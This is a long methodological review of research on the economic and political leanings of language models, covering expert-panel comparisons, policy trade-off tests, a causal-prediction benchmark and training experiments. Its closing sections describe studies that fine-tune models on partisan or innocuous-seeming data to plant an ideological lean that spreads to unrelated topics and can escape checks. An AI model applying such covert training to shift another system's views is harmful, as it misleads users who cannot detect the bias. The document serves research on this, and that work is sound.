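Numbering the answers from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its share gives an expected vote of 4.7 at the lower setting and 3.5 at the higher one.

With this method, "strongly agree" had an average share of 22.3 per cent and "strongly disagree" 13.9 per cent. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning is more forceful than their votes. They report that moderate changes to T do not affect their main findings. But T is set so low that a difference of 0.01 in similarity makes one share almost three times another, and some of the forcefulness may therefore come from the formula.

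The method may also misclassify the models' reasoning. Contradictory sentences, such as "a higher minimum wage costs jobs" and "a higher minimum wage does not cost jobs", use nearly the same words and can have very similar embeddings. The method classified 35 per cent of the models' reasoning as opposing the statements, although only 28 per cent of their votes did. The positions it assigned matched the panel's modal vote on at most 38 per cent of items, far less often than the models' actual votes did. Either the models often argued against their own answers in the same short reply, or the method often got their position wrong. Gürdal and Torul could have checked whether the method recovered the economists' votes from their published comments, but they report no such test.

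### Simulated economists

Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three economists on all 885 items to find out which way the models' reasoning leaned. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley represented the interventionist side, and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution represented the market side. The researchers used the embedding method to turn the simulated justifications into votes and measured how far each model's reasoning was from each simulated economist's.

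On average, the models were closest to the simulated Acemoglu (a distance of 1.10), followed by Saez (1.12) and Cochrane (1.16), but these distances are nearly the same. The difference is clearer on the 346 items where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart. On those items, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu, and Grok 4.1 was marginally closer to Cochrane. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 Chat, which leaned furthest towards Acemoglu, were closer to him on about 55 per cent of these items and closer to Cochrane on about 30 per cent.

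However, the result depends on Claude's portrayal of these economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sample justifications and the three simulated economists, and was also one of the models tested. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the samples may favour Claude models. Claude may also have caricatured the economists, which is probably a bigger problem. Suppose the simulated Cochrane strongly disagrees with a statement (1) and the simulated Acemoglu agrees (4). A model whose reasoning is neutral (3) is two points from Cochrane and one from Acemoglu, so it counts as interventionist. If Claude made Cochrane more extreme than Acemoglu, cautious models would appear to lean towards Acemoglu whatever their views.

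Acemoglu sits on the panel, so his real votes would have been a better basis for comparison. In a Kent Clark Center poll on the economic effects of artificial intelligence, for example, he voted "uncertain" on the first statement, with a confidence of 6.

In an appendix, Gürdal and Torul compare the models with real panellists, and the results do not fit the idea of freshwater votes and saltwater reasoning. The votes of eight of the 15 models correlated most strongly with those of Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for his work on inequality and social mobility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the eight, although it had the largest freshwater tilt in the earlier table. Its reasoning was closest to the votes of Chad Syverson, who teaches at Chicago. These pairings are only suggestive, because the best match among so many economists is partly luck and some economists may have shared as few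 as 50 items with the model. But they point in the opposite direction from the headline result, so neither lean seems well established.

### The effect of asking for an economist's opinion

All these results come from models told to act as expert economists. The prompt also called each item an "IGM poll question", using the panel's former name, which may have encouraged models to recall how the panel had voted. Gürdal and Torul used no other prompt and list this among the study's limitations. Running the same items without the role would show how much of the agreement with economists remains in answers to ordinary users.

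Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether assigning a role changes a model's answers. In *Prompting for Policy*, giving GPT-4o a persona did not measurably improve its economic forecasts. This suggests that a role does not add knowledge, but it might still change which opinions a model expresses. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) asked models to act either as "delegates" or as "trustees" concerned with long-term interests, and scored their agreement with the model's default position or with expert consensus. For the statement "We should increase the minimum wage", switching from delegate to trustee raised GPT-4o's score from 0.65 to 0.95 but lowered Claude Sonnet's from 0.36 to 0.28.

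Asking models to answer as economists may also help explain why they look more centrist here than on political questionnaires. A model that favours higher taxes on the rich when asked for its own view could still answer, as an economist, that a particular tax would raise little revenue.

### Carbon pricing and a survey of climate-policy experts

In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave ChatGPT questions from a survey of almost 800 social and natural scientists who had published on climate policy. They conclude that ChatGPT was less biased than experts from particular disciplines but seemed to weigh all information equally, whether or not it was relevant. The finding on bias is hard to interpret because the experts' average answers differed by discipline, so there is no agreed position to measure bias against.

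ChatGPT avoided extremes here too. It rated the importance of six policy instruments from 1 to 5 and gave none a 5. On ten statements about carbon pricing, it never chose "strongly disagree". Its labels were not always reliable. For example, it gave one statement a 4 but called this "strongly agree", which was 5 on the scale.

Its ratings of individual instruments are more revealing, because ChatGPT judged each one by four criteria and gave all four the highest possible importance.

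| | Reduces emissions | Low cost | Fair to poorer people | Politically feasible | Importance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | High | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 4 |
| Carbon tax | Moderate to high | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | 4 |
| Cap-and-trade | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | 3 |

Cap-and-trade limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits. ChatGPT rated it at least as highly as the carbon tax on all four criteria, yet considered it less important. No set of positive weights on these criteria can produce that ranking. Salekpay and colleagues were surprised by the low importance rating, given that the EU's emissions trading system is the most successful example of carbon pricing.

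The equal ratings for regulation and the carbon tax are easier to understand, because ChatGPT rated the tax as cheaper but regulation as fairer and politically easier. Nearly all the economists on Booth's panel also rated the tax as cheaper. A user who reads ChatGPT's answer could agree with the economists about cost and still prefer regulation.

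## Tests of policy trade-offs and of predicted economic effects

Chupilkin tests how chat models weigh the outcomes of a policy, while Lee and colleagues test which effects models expect. Both studies report a lean to the left or towards intervention. But the weights depend on how large Chupilkin made each outcome in the scenarios. In the test of expected effects, models that guessed in line with the published literature would show much of the reported lean, and three recent models show no such lean.

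### How models trade off outcomes

In the first version of the study, from July 2025, GPT-4o mini scored every combination of the seven outcomes for five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each figure in the table is the change in the score (out of 100) when one outcome moves from its low to its high setting and the others stay the same. Chupilkin repeated only the stimulus scenarios on the other four models.

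| Outcome | GPT-4o mini (all five policies) | GPT-4o (stimulus) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (stimulus) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (stimulus) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (stimulus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | −15.9 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| High environmental harm | −14.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| High inequality | −14.3 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| High risk to financial stability | −12.7 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
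| High public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| High inflation | −7.1 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| High growth | +2.9 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

GPT-4o mini's scores are almost a simple sum of the effects of each outcome. The best combination of outcomes averaged 99.3 and the worst 25.9, a difference of 73 points, and the seven coefficients add up to 76. High unemployment lowers a proposal's score by 15.9 points, about as much as high debt and high inflation together (16.1). A proposal that raised both growth and inequality would score about 11 points lower.

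The weights also vary with the policy. GPT-4o mini deducted 12.9 points for high inflation when it played a central-bank governor, but only 5 to 6 when it played a minister. High growth added 5.5 points to a regulatory reform but had no detectable effect on an interest-rate decision.

Unemployment had the largest effect on all five models' scores, but the order of the other factors varied, although Chupilkin describes the results as remarkably consistent across models. High debt lowered GPT-4o's scores more than high inequality did, and inflation lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores almost as much as debt did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores depended almost entirely on unemployment. Its median score was 25 and its mean 48.6, as one would expect if it rejected most packages with high unemployment and supported most of the others.

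### How the size of each contrast affects the weights

Growth has the smallest coefficient partly because Chupilkin gave it a narrow range. It rises by 2 percentage points in the high setting and by 0.5 in the low one, so even "low" growth is better than the forecast. Inequality ranges from a clear improvement to a clear deterioration, since his measure, the Gini coefficient, falls by 2 points in the low setting and rises by 2 in the high one. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it.

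| Outcome | Low setting | High setting | Change in GPT-4o mini's score | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 points above forecast | 2 points above forecast | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Inflation | near 2% | 5% | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| Inequality (Gini) | falls by 2 points | rises by 2 points | −14.3 | −3.6 |
| Public debt | below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 | −0.3 |

The coefficient for inequality is about five times the one for growth, but the effect per point is less than twice as large. Neither ratio measures their relative importance, because growth and the Gini scale are in different units, and the experiment doesn't establish how many points of one are worth a point of the other. The experiment gave no numbers for environmental harm or financial stability. It described emissions and local pollution only as increasing or decreasing, so the model's response depends on how large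 a change it assumed.

Chupilkin addressed some of this in a revised version in December 2025, which varied the numbers. The models' scores moved in intuitive directions, but a loss moved them more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). If the models in the July version had the same tendency, inequality and pollution would have looked more important than growth, because the settings for inequality and pollution ran from a gain to a loss, while both growth settings were gains.

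The revised version also reverses the finding on growth. It reports that most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low public debt. In the July version, growth came last in most scenarios, which was one of the more surprising parts of the claim that the models lean left. The preference for low unemployment and low inequality is better established because it appears in both versions and, in the revised one, holds even for decisions about monetary policy.

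### Whether these weights are left-wing

Chupilkin did not give the scenarios to people, so his results cannot show that the models weigh unemployment more heavily than voters or economists do. Most people may well also put unemployment ahead of inflation. Blanchflower (2014) estimated, from surveys of more than 1.2 million Europeans between 1975 and 2012, that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment lowers well-being over five times as much as the same rise in inflation. GPT-4o mini's penalty for high unemployment was 2.2 times its penalty for high inflation. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because Chupilkin's is based on whole contrasts rather than one-point rises, but nothing here suggests that the model gives inflation unusually little weight.

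Researchers can run similar experiments on people. *Processing macroeconomic signals* (2025) studies how voters respond to growth, unemployment, inflation and stock markets when they hear about several at once. Sorribas-Navarro, in *Balancing Progressivity and Efficiency*, showed people in Brazil, Spain and the United States pairs of imaginary income-tax proposals and used their choices to estimate how they trade growth against redistribution. Researchers could ask a chat model the same questions and compare how it weighs these factors with how people do.

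The weights are also weak evidence of whether the model prefers government or markets, because a market-oriented economist wants low unemployment too and disagrees with an interventionist mainly about how to get it. GPT-4o mini gave its highest average score (64.5) to trade liberalisation, the only plainly market-oriented policy of the five, and gave the fiscal stimulus 61.1. The tax and regulation prompts do not specify whether taxes would rise or fall or whether rules would become stricter. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the model prefers intervention for its own sake when the outcomes are fixed.

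The main remaining evidence for a left lean is therefore the weight models give to inequality, on which other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models distribute welfare and found an underlying utilitarian preference, which puts the total benefit ahead of an even distribution. Offering rewards for equal distributions, threatening penalties for unequal ones or appealing to fairness moved the models towards equality without removing this preference. In a study reported by Investment Executive, a financial trade publication, models instead favoured equality from the start. When they divided money between themselves and another party, most offered close to an even split, and the models showed a stronger aversion to unequal outcomes than is typical of people. But this apparent fairness was fragile when the researchers reworded the task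 to hide its economic context.

### Finding economic questions on which the two sides expect different effects

Lee and colleagues took their questions from *EconCausal*, a collection of 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. These were working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, that later appeared in one of five leading economics or three leading finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and extracted pairs of causes and outcomes, and the researchers kept the pairs that came up at least twice. Other models then scored the quality of each finding, and the researchers discarded 27.3 per cent of the findings. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6 per cent of the findings in it that had passed this filter, so roughly one in seven findings in the collection may be flawed.

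Each finding's label (positive, negative, none or mixed) comes from the analysis the paper's authors preferred. "None" means no statistically significant effect. Models need the context because the same policy can have different effects in different places. In one example, the context is a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession.

To pick out the contested findings, Lee and colleagues asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which effect an intervention-oriented person and a market-oriented person would each expect. They told the models that most findings are not contested and that a disagreement counted only if it came directly from the divide between government and markets. For example, the effect of a corporate tax rate on business investment qualified, but the effect of an oil-price shock on inflation did not. A finding was classed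 as contested if the models' majority answer differed between the two people.

This produced 1,056 contested findings, about a tenth of the collection:

- in 507, the published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation
- in 371, it matched the market-oriented expectation
- in the other 178, it matched neither.

Lee and colleagues measured the lean on the 878 findings that matched one side or the other, using two formulas:

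**accuracy gap = accuracy on the 507 intervention findings − accuracy on the 371 market findings**

**error bias = 100 × (intervention-leaning errors − market-leaning errors) / all errors**

A positive accuracy gap or error bias is supposed to show a lean towards intervention. This holds for the accuracy gap, but a model that treats both sides equally will have a negative error bias, because it can make market-leaning errors only on intervention findings, which outnumber the market findings. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time on both sets makes about 152 errors on the intervention findings and 111 on the market findings. Its error bias is −15.5 if every error takes the opposite side, and about −8 if half of its errors are "none" or "mixed". The error bias therefore understates any lean towards intervention.

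### How accurate the models were

Closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, were right on 72.5 per cent of the intervention findings and 64.1 per cent of the market findings, a gap of 8.5 points after rounding. Open models, which anyone can download, scored 66.1 and 51.9 per cent, a gap of 14.2 points. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the intervention findings. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−3.3), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.4). With this many findings, a single model's gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the three clearly leans towards the market. All three are recent, and Lee and colleagues found that newer models generally had smaller gaps.

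The result depends much less on the prompt than scores on political questionnaires do. Lee and colleagues reran 16 of the models with five other prompts, including a simpler one and one that listed the answers in random order. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 points for open ones.

Models were particularly bad at predicting that a policy would have no effect. In the wider *EconCausal* tests, they were right on 77.6 per cent of positive effects and 64.0 per cent of negative ones, but on only 19.2 per cent of findings with no significant effect. Many studies of the minimum wage, for example, find little or no effect on employment, and a model that almost always predicts an effect will be wrong about those studies whichever side it favours.

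The difference between positive and negative effects could also create a false lean, if intervention-oriented people more often expect a positive effect. Lee and colleagues tested this with a regression that adjusted for the model, the field and the difficulty of the question. Also adjusting for the direction of the published effect shrank the advantage of intervention findings by only 10.7 per cent. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high on intervention findings as on market findings.

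### The base-rate objection

A gap like this can arise even if a model has no ideological preference. The intervention-oriented expectation was right in 57.7 per cent of the 878 findings. When the models chose a side, they chose the intervention-oriented one 59.5 per cent of the time, close to that base rate.

Someone who knew nothing about the studies and guessed the intervention-oriented answer 59.5 per cent of the time would be right on 59.5 per cent of the intervention findings and 40.5 per cent of the market findings. This 19-point gap is larger than that of every model except Qwen 3-8B, although the guesses differ from the base rate by less than 2 points.

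The models did better than this, so a closer comparison is with someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side with probability g:

**accuracy on intervention findings = k + (1 − k) × g**

**accuracy on market findings = k + (1 − k) × (1 − g)**

**gap = (1 − k) × (2g − 1)**

The 20 models averaged 70.3 and 59.8 per cent, close to the 70.4 and 59.6 per cent that someone would score if they knew 30 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest at the base rate of 57.7 per cent.

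This near-perfect match is a little too favourable to the models, because the imaginary person never answers "none" or "mixed". Roughly 12 per cent of the models' answers must have been one of these to produce the published averages. Allowing for them lowers the gap expected from base-rate guessing to about 7 points, two-thirds of the 10.5 that Lee and colleagues observed.

The same calculation gives more varied results for individual models. The last column of the table shows the most that base-rate guessing could explain, given each model's overall accuracy.

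| Model | Intervention findings (% correct) | Market findings (% correct) | Gap (points) | Most that base-rate guessing explains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 48.2 | +17.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | 5.3 |
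| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | 9.3 |

Qwen 3-8B and Llama 3.3-70B lean towards intervention more than the literature can explain. GPT-5.2's gap is about what guessing at the base rate would produce. The two Claude models have a smaller gap than such guessing would produce, though they were no more accurate overall than GPT-5.2. The base rate can therefore explain most of the average gap but not the differences between models.

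Relying on the base rate is sensible for anyone who is unsure about a particular study, but a model that does this will be wrong most often about studies that go against the usual pattern, and users cannot tell its guesses from knowledge of the evidence. It is also unclear how much the models have memorised. In the *EconCausal* tests, closed models recalled a source paper's bibliographic details 22.7 per cent of the time and open models 0.6 per cent, but recalling a paper was not robustly linked to predicting its result correctly.

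### What the difficulty-matched sample shows

Lee and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because findings that support the market are harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then paired intervention and market findings from the same field with the same rating, which left 352 on each side. The average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models had a positive gap.

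The difficulty ratings are imperfect because GPT-5 mini, which produced them, was also one of the models tested and saw the correct answer when it rated each question. If it leaned towards intervention, it may have rated pro-market findings as harder because they looked surprising, and matching on those ratings would then have hidden part of the real gap. Still, a difference in difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation for the gap.

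The matched sample contains equal numbers of intervention and market findings, but this does not resolve the base-rate objection. A model answers each question separately, so the balance of the set cannot affect its answers. Someone who picked the intervention side 59.5 per cent of the time would still score 59.5 per cent on intervention findings and 40.5 per cent on market findings. Balancing does make zero the neutral point for error bias, and the number of models with a positive error bias rises from 15 to 18.

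A better check would be to give the contested questions to economists who had not read the studies. If they showed a similar gap, the models would lean no more than informed people relying on the same literature.

### Accuracy by field

The gap was positive in all seven fields that Lee and colleagues examined. It was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7), moderate in labour and financial regulation, and smallest in trade (1.0). The researchers suggest that models respond more unevenly where state intervention is a prominent ideological issue. The small gap in trade also fits the literature models learn from, in which economists have favoured free trade for decades.

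These differences are uncertain because some fields contain few findings. The regression implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for the overall gap, which scales with field size to roughly 5 points for healthcare (101 findings) and 9 points for trade (38 findings). Trade could therefore have the same gap as the average field. The evidence that healthcare's gap is above average is somewhat stronger but not conclusive.

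Base rates may also differ between fields. If studies of health policy mostly find the effects that supporters of intervention expect, a model that guessed at the base rate for that field would show a large gap there. Comparing each field's gap with the share of its findings that favour intervention would show whether the models have a lean that base rates don't explain.

### Problems with the labels and the published evidence

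The selection of contested findings depends on language models' labels of what each side believes. Many of the tested models come from the same families as the labelling models. If the labelling models tended to assign the intervention-oriented side whichever result they would predict themselves, the tested models would appear to lean that way because of how the labels were made. Lee and colleagues withheld each paper's result from the labelling prompt but included its title, which can reveal the result.

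Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the models' classifications. One accepted 93.6 per cent and the other 98.4 per cent. This is reassuring, but the professors saw each classification and only judged whether it was valid, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the findings themselves.

The published results are also an imperfect standard, because journals may be more likely to publish some findings than others and researchers choose which policies to study. Suppose that leading journals favour studies in which a government programme works. The 57.7 per cent would then overstate how often intervention-oriented expectations are correct, and a model that matched this figure would have the same bias in its answers without the test counting it as an error. If journals favour market-oriented results, the figure would be too low. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such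 selection may skew the benchmark. Their study can show that a model's predictions differ from the published results in one direction, but not whether those results are correct.

### Whether an example changes the lean

Lee and colleagues also tested whether one worked example in the prompt would correct the models' answers. The example was a finding from a paper on a similar topic, and it was either uncontested, pro-intervention or pro-market. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

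| Example in the prompt | Closed models: intervention findings | Closed models: market findings | Gap | Open models: intervention findings | Open models: market findings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 64.1 | +8.5 | 66.1 | 51.9 | +14.2 |
| Uncontested | 66.8 | 65.0 | +1.8 | 55.3 | 54.2 | +1.1 |
| Supports intervention | 67.5 | 66.9 | +0.6 | 57.1 | 55.2 | +1.9 |
| Supports the market | 63.5 | 66.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | 57.0 | −1.7 |

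The researchers conclude that a single example does not reliably remove the lean. Models reacted very differently. On market findings, for instance, Qwen 3-14B was right 66.4 per cent of the time after a market example and 48.1 per cent after an intervention example, while Claude Opus 4.6 did better after the intervention example (80.0 per cent) than after the market example (68.8 per cent).

But the gap in the averages nearly disappears with any example, even an uncontested one, mainly because accuracy on intervention findings is lower. This does not show that examples remove the lean, because the rows cover different questions. The first row uses all 878 findings, whereas the rows with contested examples use only 125 to 158 pairs of question and example for each type of finding.

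Showing a model a relevant example can make its prediction worse. *EconCausal* includes 124 pairs of comparable studies that reported different effects. Models predicted the second study's result correctly 55.8 per cent of the time without seeing the first study's result, but only 44.3 per cent of the time after seeing it, often because they copied it. A user who pastes one study of a minimum-wage rise into a chat and asks about another city could likewise get a less accurate prediction, whichever side of the debate the study supports.

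## Training experiments on where the economic lean comes from

A chat model could pick up an economic lean from its initial training text, from training meant to make it truthful, or from the answers its developer later uses to tune it. Researchers test these explanations by changing one part of a model's training and measuring its answers again. Partisan text and tuning can both shift a model's economic answers. Truthfulness training can too, but it has almost no effect on answers about taxes and minimum wages. None of the experiments shows what shaped ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers do not publish the training data.

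### Partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, and three from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so the researchers had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability it gave to words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of their opposites.

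The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. Training on news changed RoBERTa's economic score by an average of 0.90 points and its social score by 0.64. Training on Reddit changed the economic score by 0.61 points and the social score by 1.60. Feng and colleagues suggest that news outlets write more about the economy, while political arguments on Reddit are more often about social issues.

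These economic shifts are small on a 20-point scale. Even training on the news articles shifted the score less than reversing one economic answer typically would. RoBERTa stayed near the economic centre even when trained for longer and on more partisan text. Right-leaning text is also not always market-oriented. RoBERTa was further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts written since Donald Trump took office in 2017 than after training on earlier posts from the same communities.

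Commercial models are not trained only on one side's newspapers, so the political balance of ordinary training data matters. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* About 5 per cent of the documents used in the first stage of training had a clear political leaning, and among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The data for later tuning, available only for OLMo 3, contained less political content but were more lopsided, with left-to-right ratios of 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier that labelled the documents missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

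These findings cover politics in general, but Ceron and colleagues also measured support for eight policy positions in the documents and in the models' answers. The answers mostly supported a larger welfare state and opposed "liberal economic policy", which in the European sense means freer markets. Positions with more support in the documents usually had more support in the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.88. The association is strong, but each correlation rests on only eight positions, and the researchers say that it does not establish cause.

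The stance on the welfare state was stronger in the tuning data than in the first-stage data, but the reverse was true for free-market policy. If the data do cause the lean, a model's views on redistribution and on markets may come partly from different stages of training.

### Training on true statements

Later tuning often uses a reward model to rate candidate replies. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding truth alone would produce a political lean.

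The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements. One collection was based on Wikipedia, one on science questions, and one on questions designed to draw out false answers. The fourth contained simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement in each pair. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment", and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

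Left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences between replies also leaned left.

The lean varied considerably by topic. Each figure in the table is the topic's estimate plus the overall preference for left-leaning statements. A positive figure means right-leaning statements scored higher.

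| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Income inequality | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |

(The two columns use different reward scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.)

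Reward models trained on true statements leaned clearly left on labour unions and slightly right on taxes, but showed almost no left lean on the minimum wage or healthcare. Training on true statements therefore doesn't explain well why a chat model would support higher minimum wages or higher taxes on the rich. Human preferences may better explain support for a higher minimum wage, because reward models trained on them leaned clearly left on that issue. They don't explain a lean on taxes either, since the figure of +0.13 is too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is also rough because the two groups of reward models started from different base models.

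Fulay and colleagues checked the truth data for political content by searching for political keywords and labelling the matches by hand. They found some in about 2 per cent of the questions designed to draw out false answers and in less than 1 per cent of the examples in the other collections. They removed this material before training, so it cannot explain the result. A separate search with GPT-3.5, covering 1,000 examples from each collection, also found very little political content.

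Writing style was another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text containing that word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result there. It did not reproduce the lean for the other three collections.

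The cause of the remaining lean is unknown. One possibility is the test itself. Many of the political statements are about what government should do, which makes them neither true nor false, and GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. It may have made the left-leaning versions sound more like statements of fact in ways that a three-word sequence does not capture. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment directly, although Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence that training for truthfulness adds to a left lean. (Whether a lean that comes with greater truthfulness would count as a bias is a separate question.)

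### Tuning on openly partisan answers

Developers and their customers can also change a finished chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of sample questions and answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on openly partisan answers about one topic at a time. One of the six topics was the economy and inequality, on which both models leaned left before this training.

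The researchers scored answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right), so the largest possible shift was 2. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5's answers on the economy by nearly that much. It also shifted answers on topics the training had not covered, and as few as 100 examples were enough to produce a shift. GPT-4 wrote the partisan answers and graded the results, but its grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

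### Three sets of answers to the same economics questions

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether training a model on dry, respectable economics could give it a political lean, an obvious risk with answers written to be partisan. They wrote 200 economics questions and used a language model to produce three answers to each: one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced. All three used technical, academic prose and kept to economics. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

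One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer recommends "narrow, well-defined tax bases with low rates". The left-leaning answer calls capital income and wealth "essential components of a progressive tax system". In the balanced answer, the choice depends on "balancing efficiency, equity, and administrative considerations".

Some claims in the answers are more disputed than Graham and colleagues suggest when they describe the answers as factually defensible. One claim in the right-leaning answer is that high tax rates on capital and high earners often reduce revenue, whereas Booth's panel almost unanimously expected a small rise in the top US rate to increase revenue. The two claims are compatible, since rates could be much higher than they are in the United States, but the answer could easily mislead a reader.

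GPT-4.1 scored the models' answers to new questions after training, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The original model scored 0.54 on economics. The table shows how far each version moved from the original, with negative figures for a move to the right.

| Questions | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
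| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten non-economic topics | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

The models moved almost as far on other topics as on economics. Rewriting the answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style weakened the effect but did not remove it. Switching to 62 practical questions about business and finance, such as how to set prices or forecast revenue, did not remove it either.

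The most troubling change was in the model trained on right-leaning answers about economics. Graham and colleagues asked each model for an opinion on eight subjects, such as immigrants and gay marriage, in questions that did not invite an extreme reply. This model gave an extreme answer 28 per cent of the time, while the original model and the one trained on balanced answers never did.

### An economic lean from training on other subjects

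The effect also runs in the other direction. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about musical taste, with answers in the voice of either a conservative country fan or a progressive pop and hip-hop fan. They then asked the models the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans.

On questions about economic inequality, the model with progressive musical taste was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.15 on a measure from 0 to 1, about the same as the model trained on left-leaning economics (0.14). The model with a taste for country music was closer to Republicans by 0.06, while the model trained on right-leaning economics was equally close to both parties. A developer who checks only the economic training data could therefore miss the source of an economic lean.

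A model's partisan gap can grow without the model becoming more similar to the side it leans toward. Across all the Pew questions, training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning economics made it less similar to Republicans and also slightly less similar to Democrats. Training it on right-leaning economics made it more similar to Republicans and left its similarity to Democrats unchanged.

### How well the controls work

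Some of the controls are convincing. Answers to questions about hobbies and games barely changed, and accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point for all the economics models. The result also holds without GPT-4.1 as a judge. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, they chose the left-leaning one 23 per cent of the time after right-leaning training, 60 per cent after balanced training and 84 per cent after left-leaning training.

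Graham and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning does more than showing the original model five of the training answers in its prompt. On economics it hardly did, as the examples alone moved the model by 0.22 in either direction. On the ten other topics, left-leaning examples moved it by 0.15, more than three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning, but right-leaning examples moved it by only 0.01. The finding that fine-tuning spreads a lean much further than prompting therefore applies mainly to right-leaning answers.

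Mixing an equal number of ordinary assistant answers into the training data halved the left shift on these topics and almost eliminated the right shift. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which right-leaning training has to overcome.

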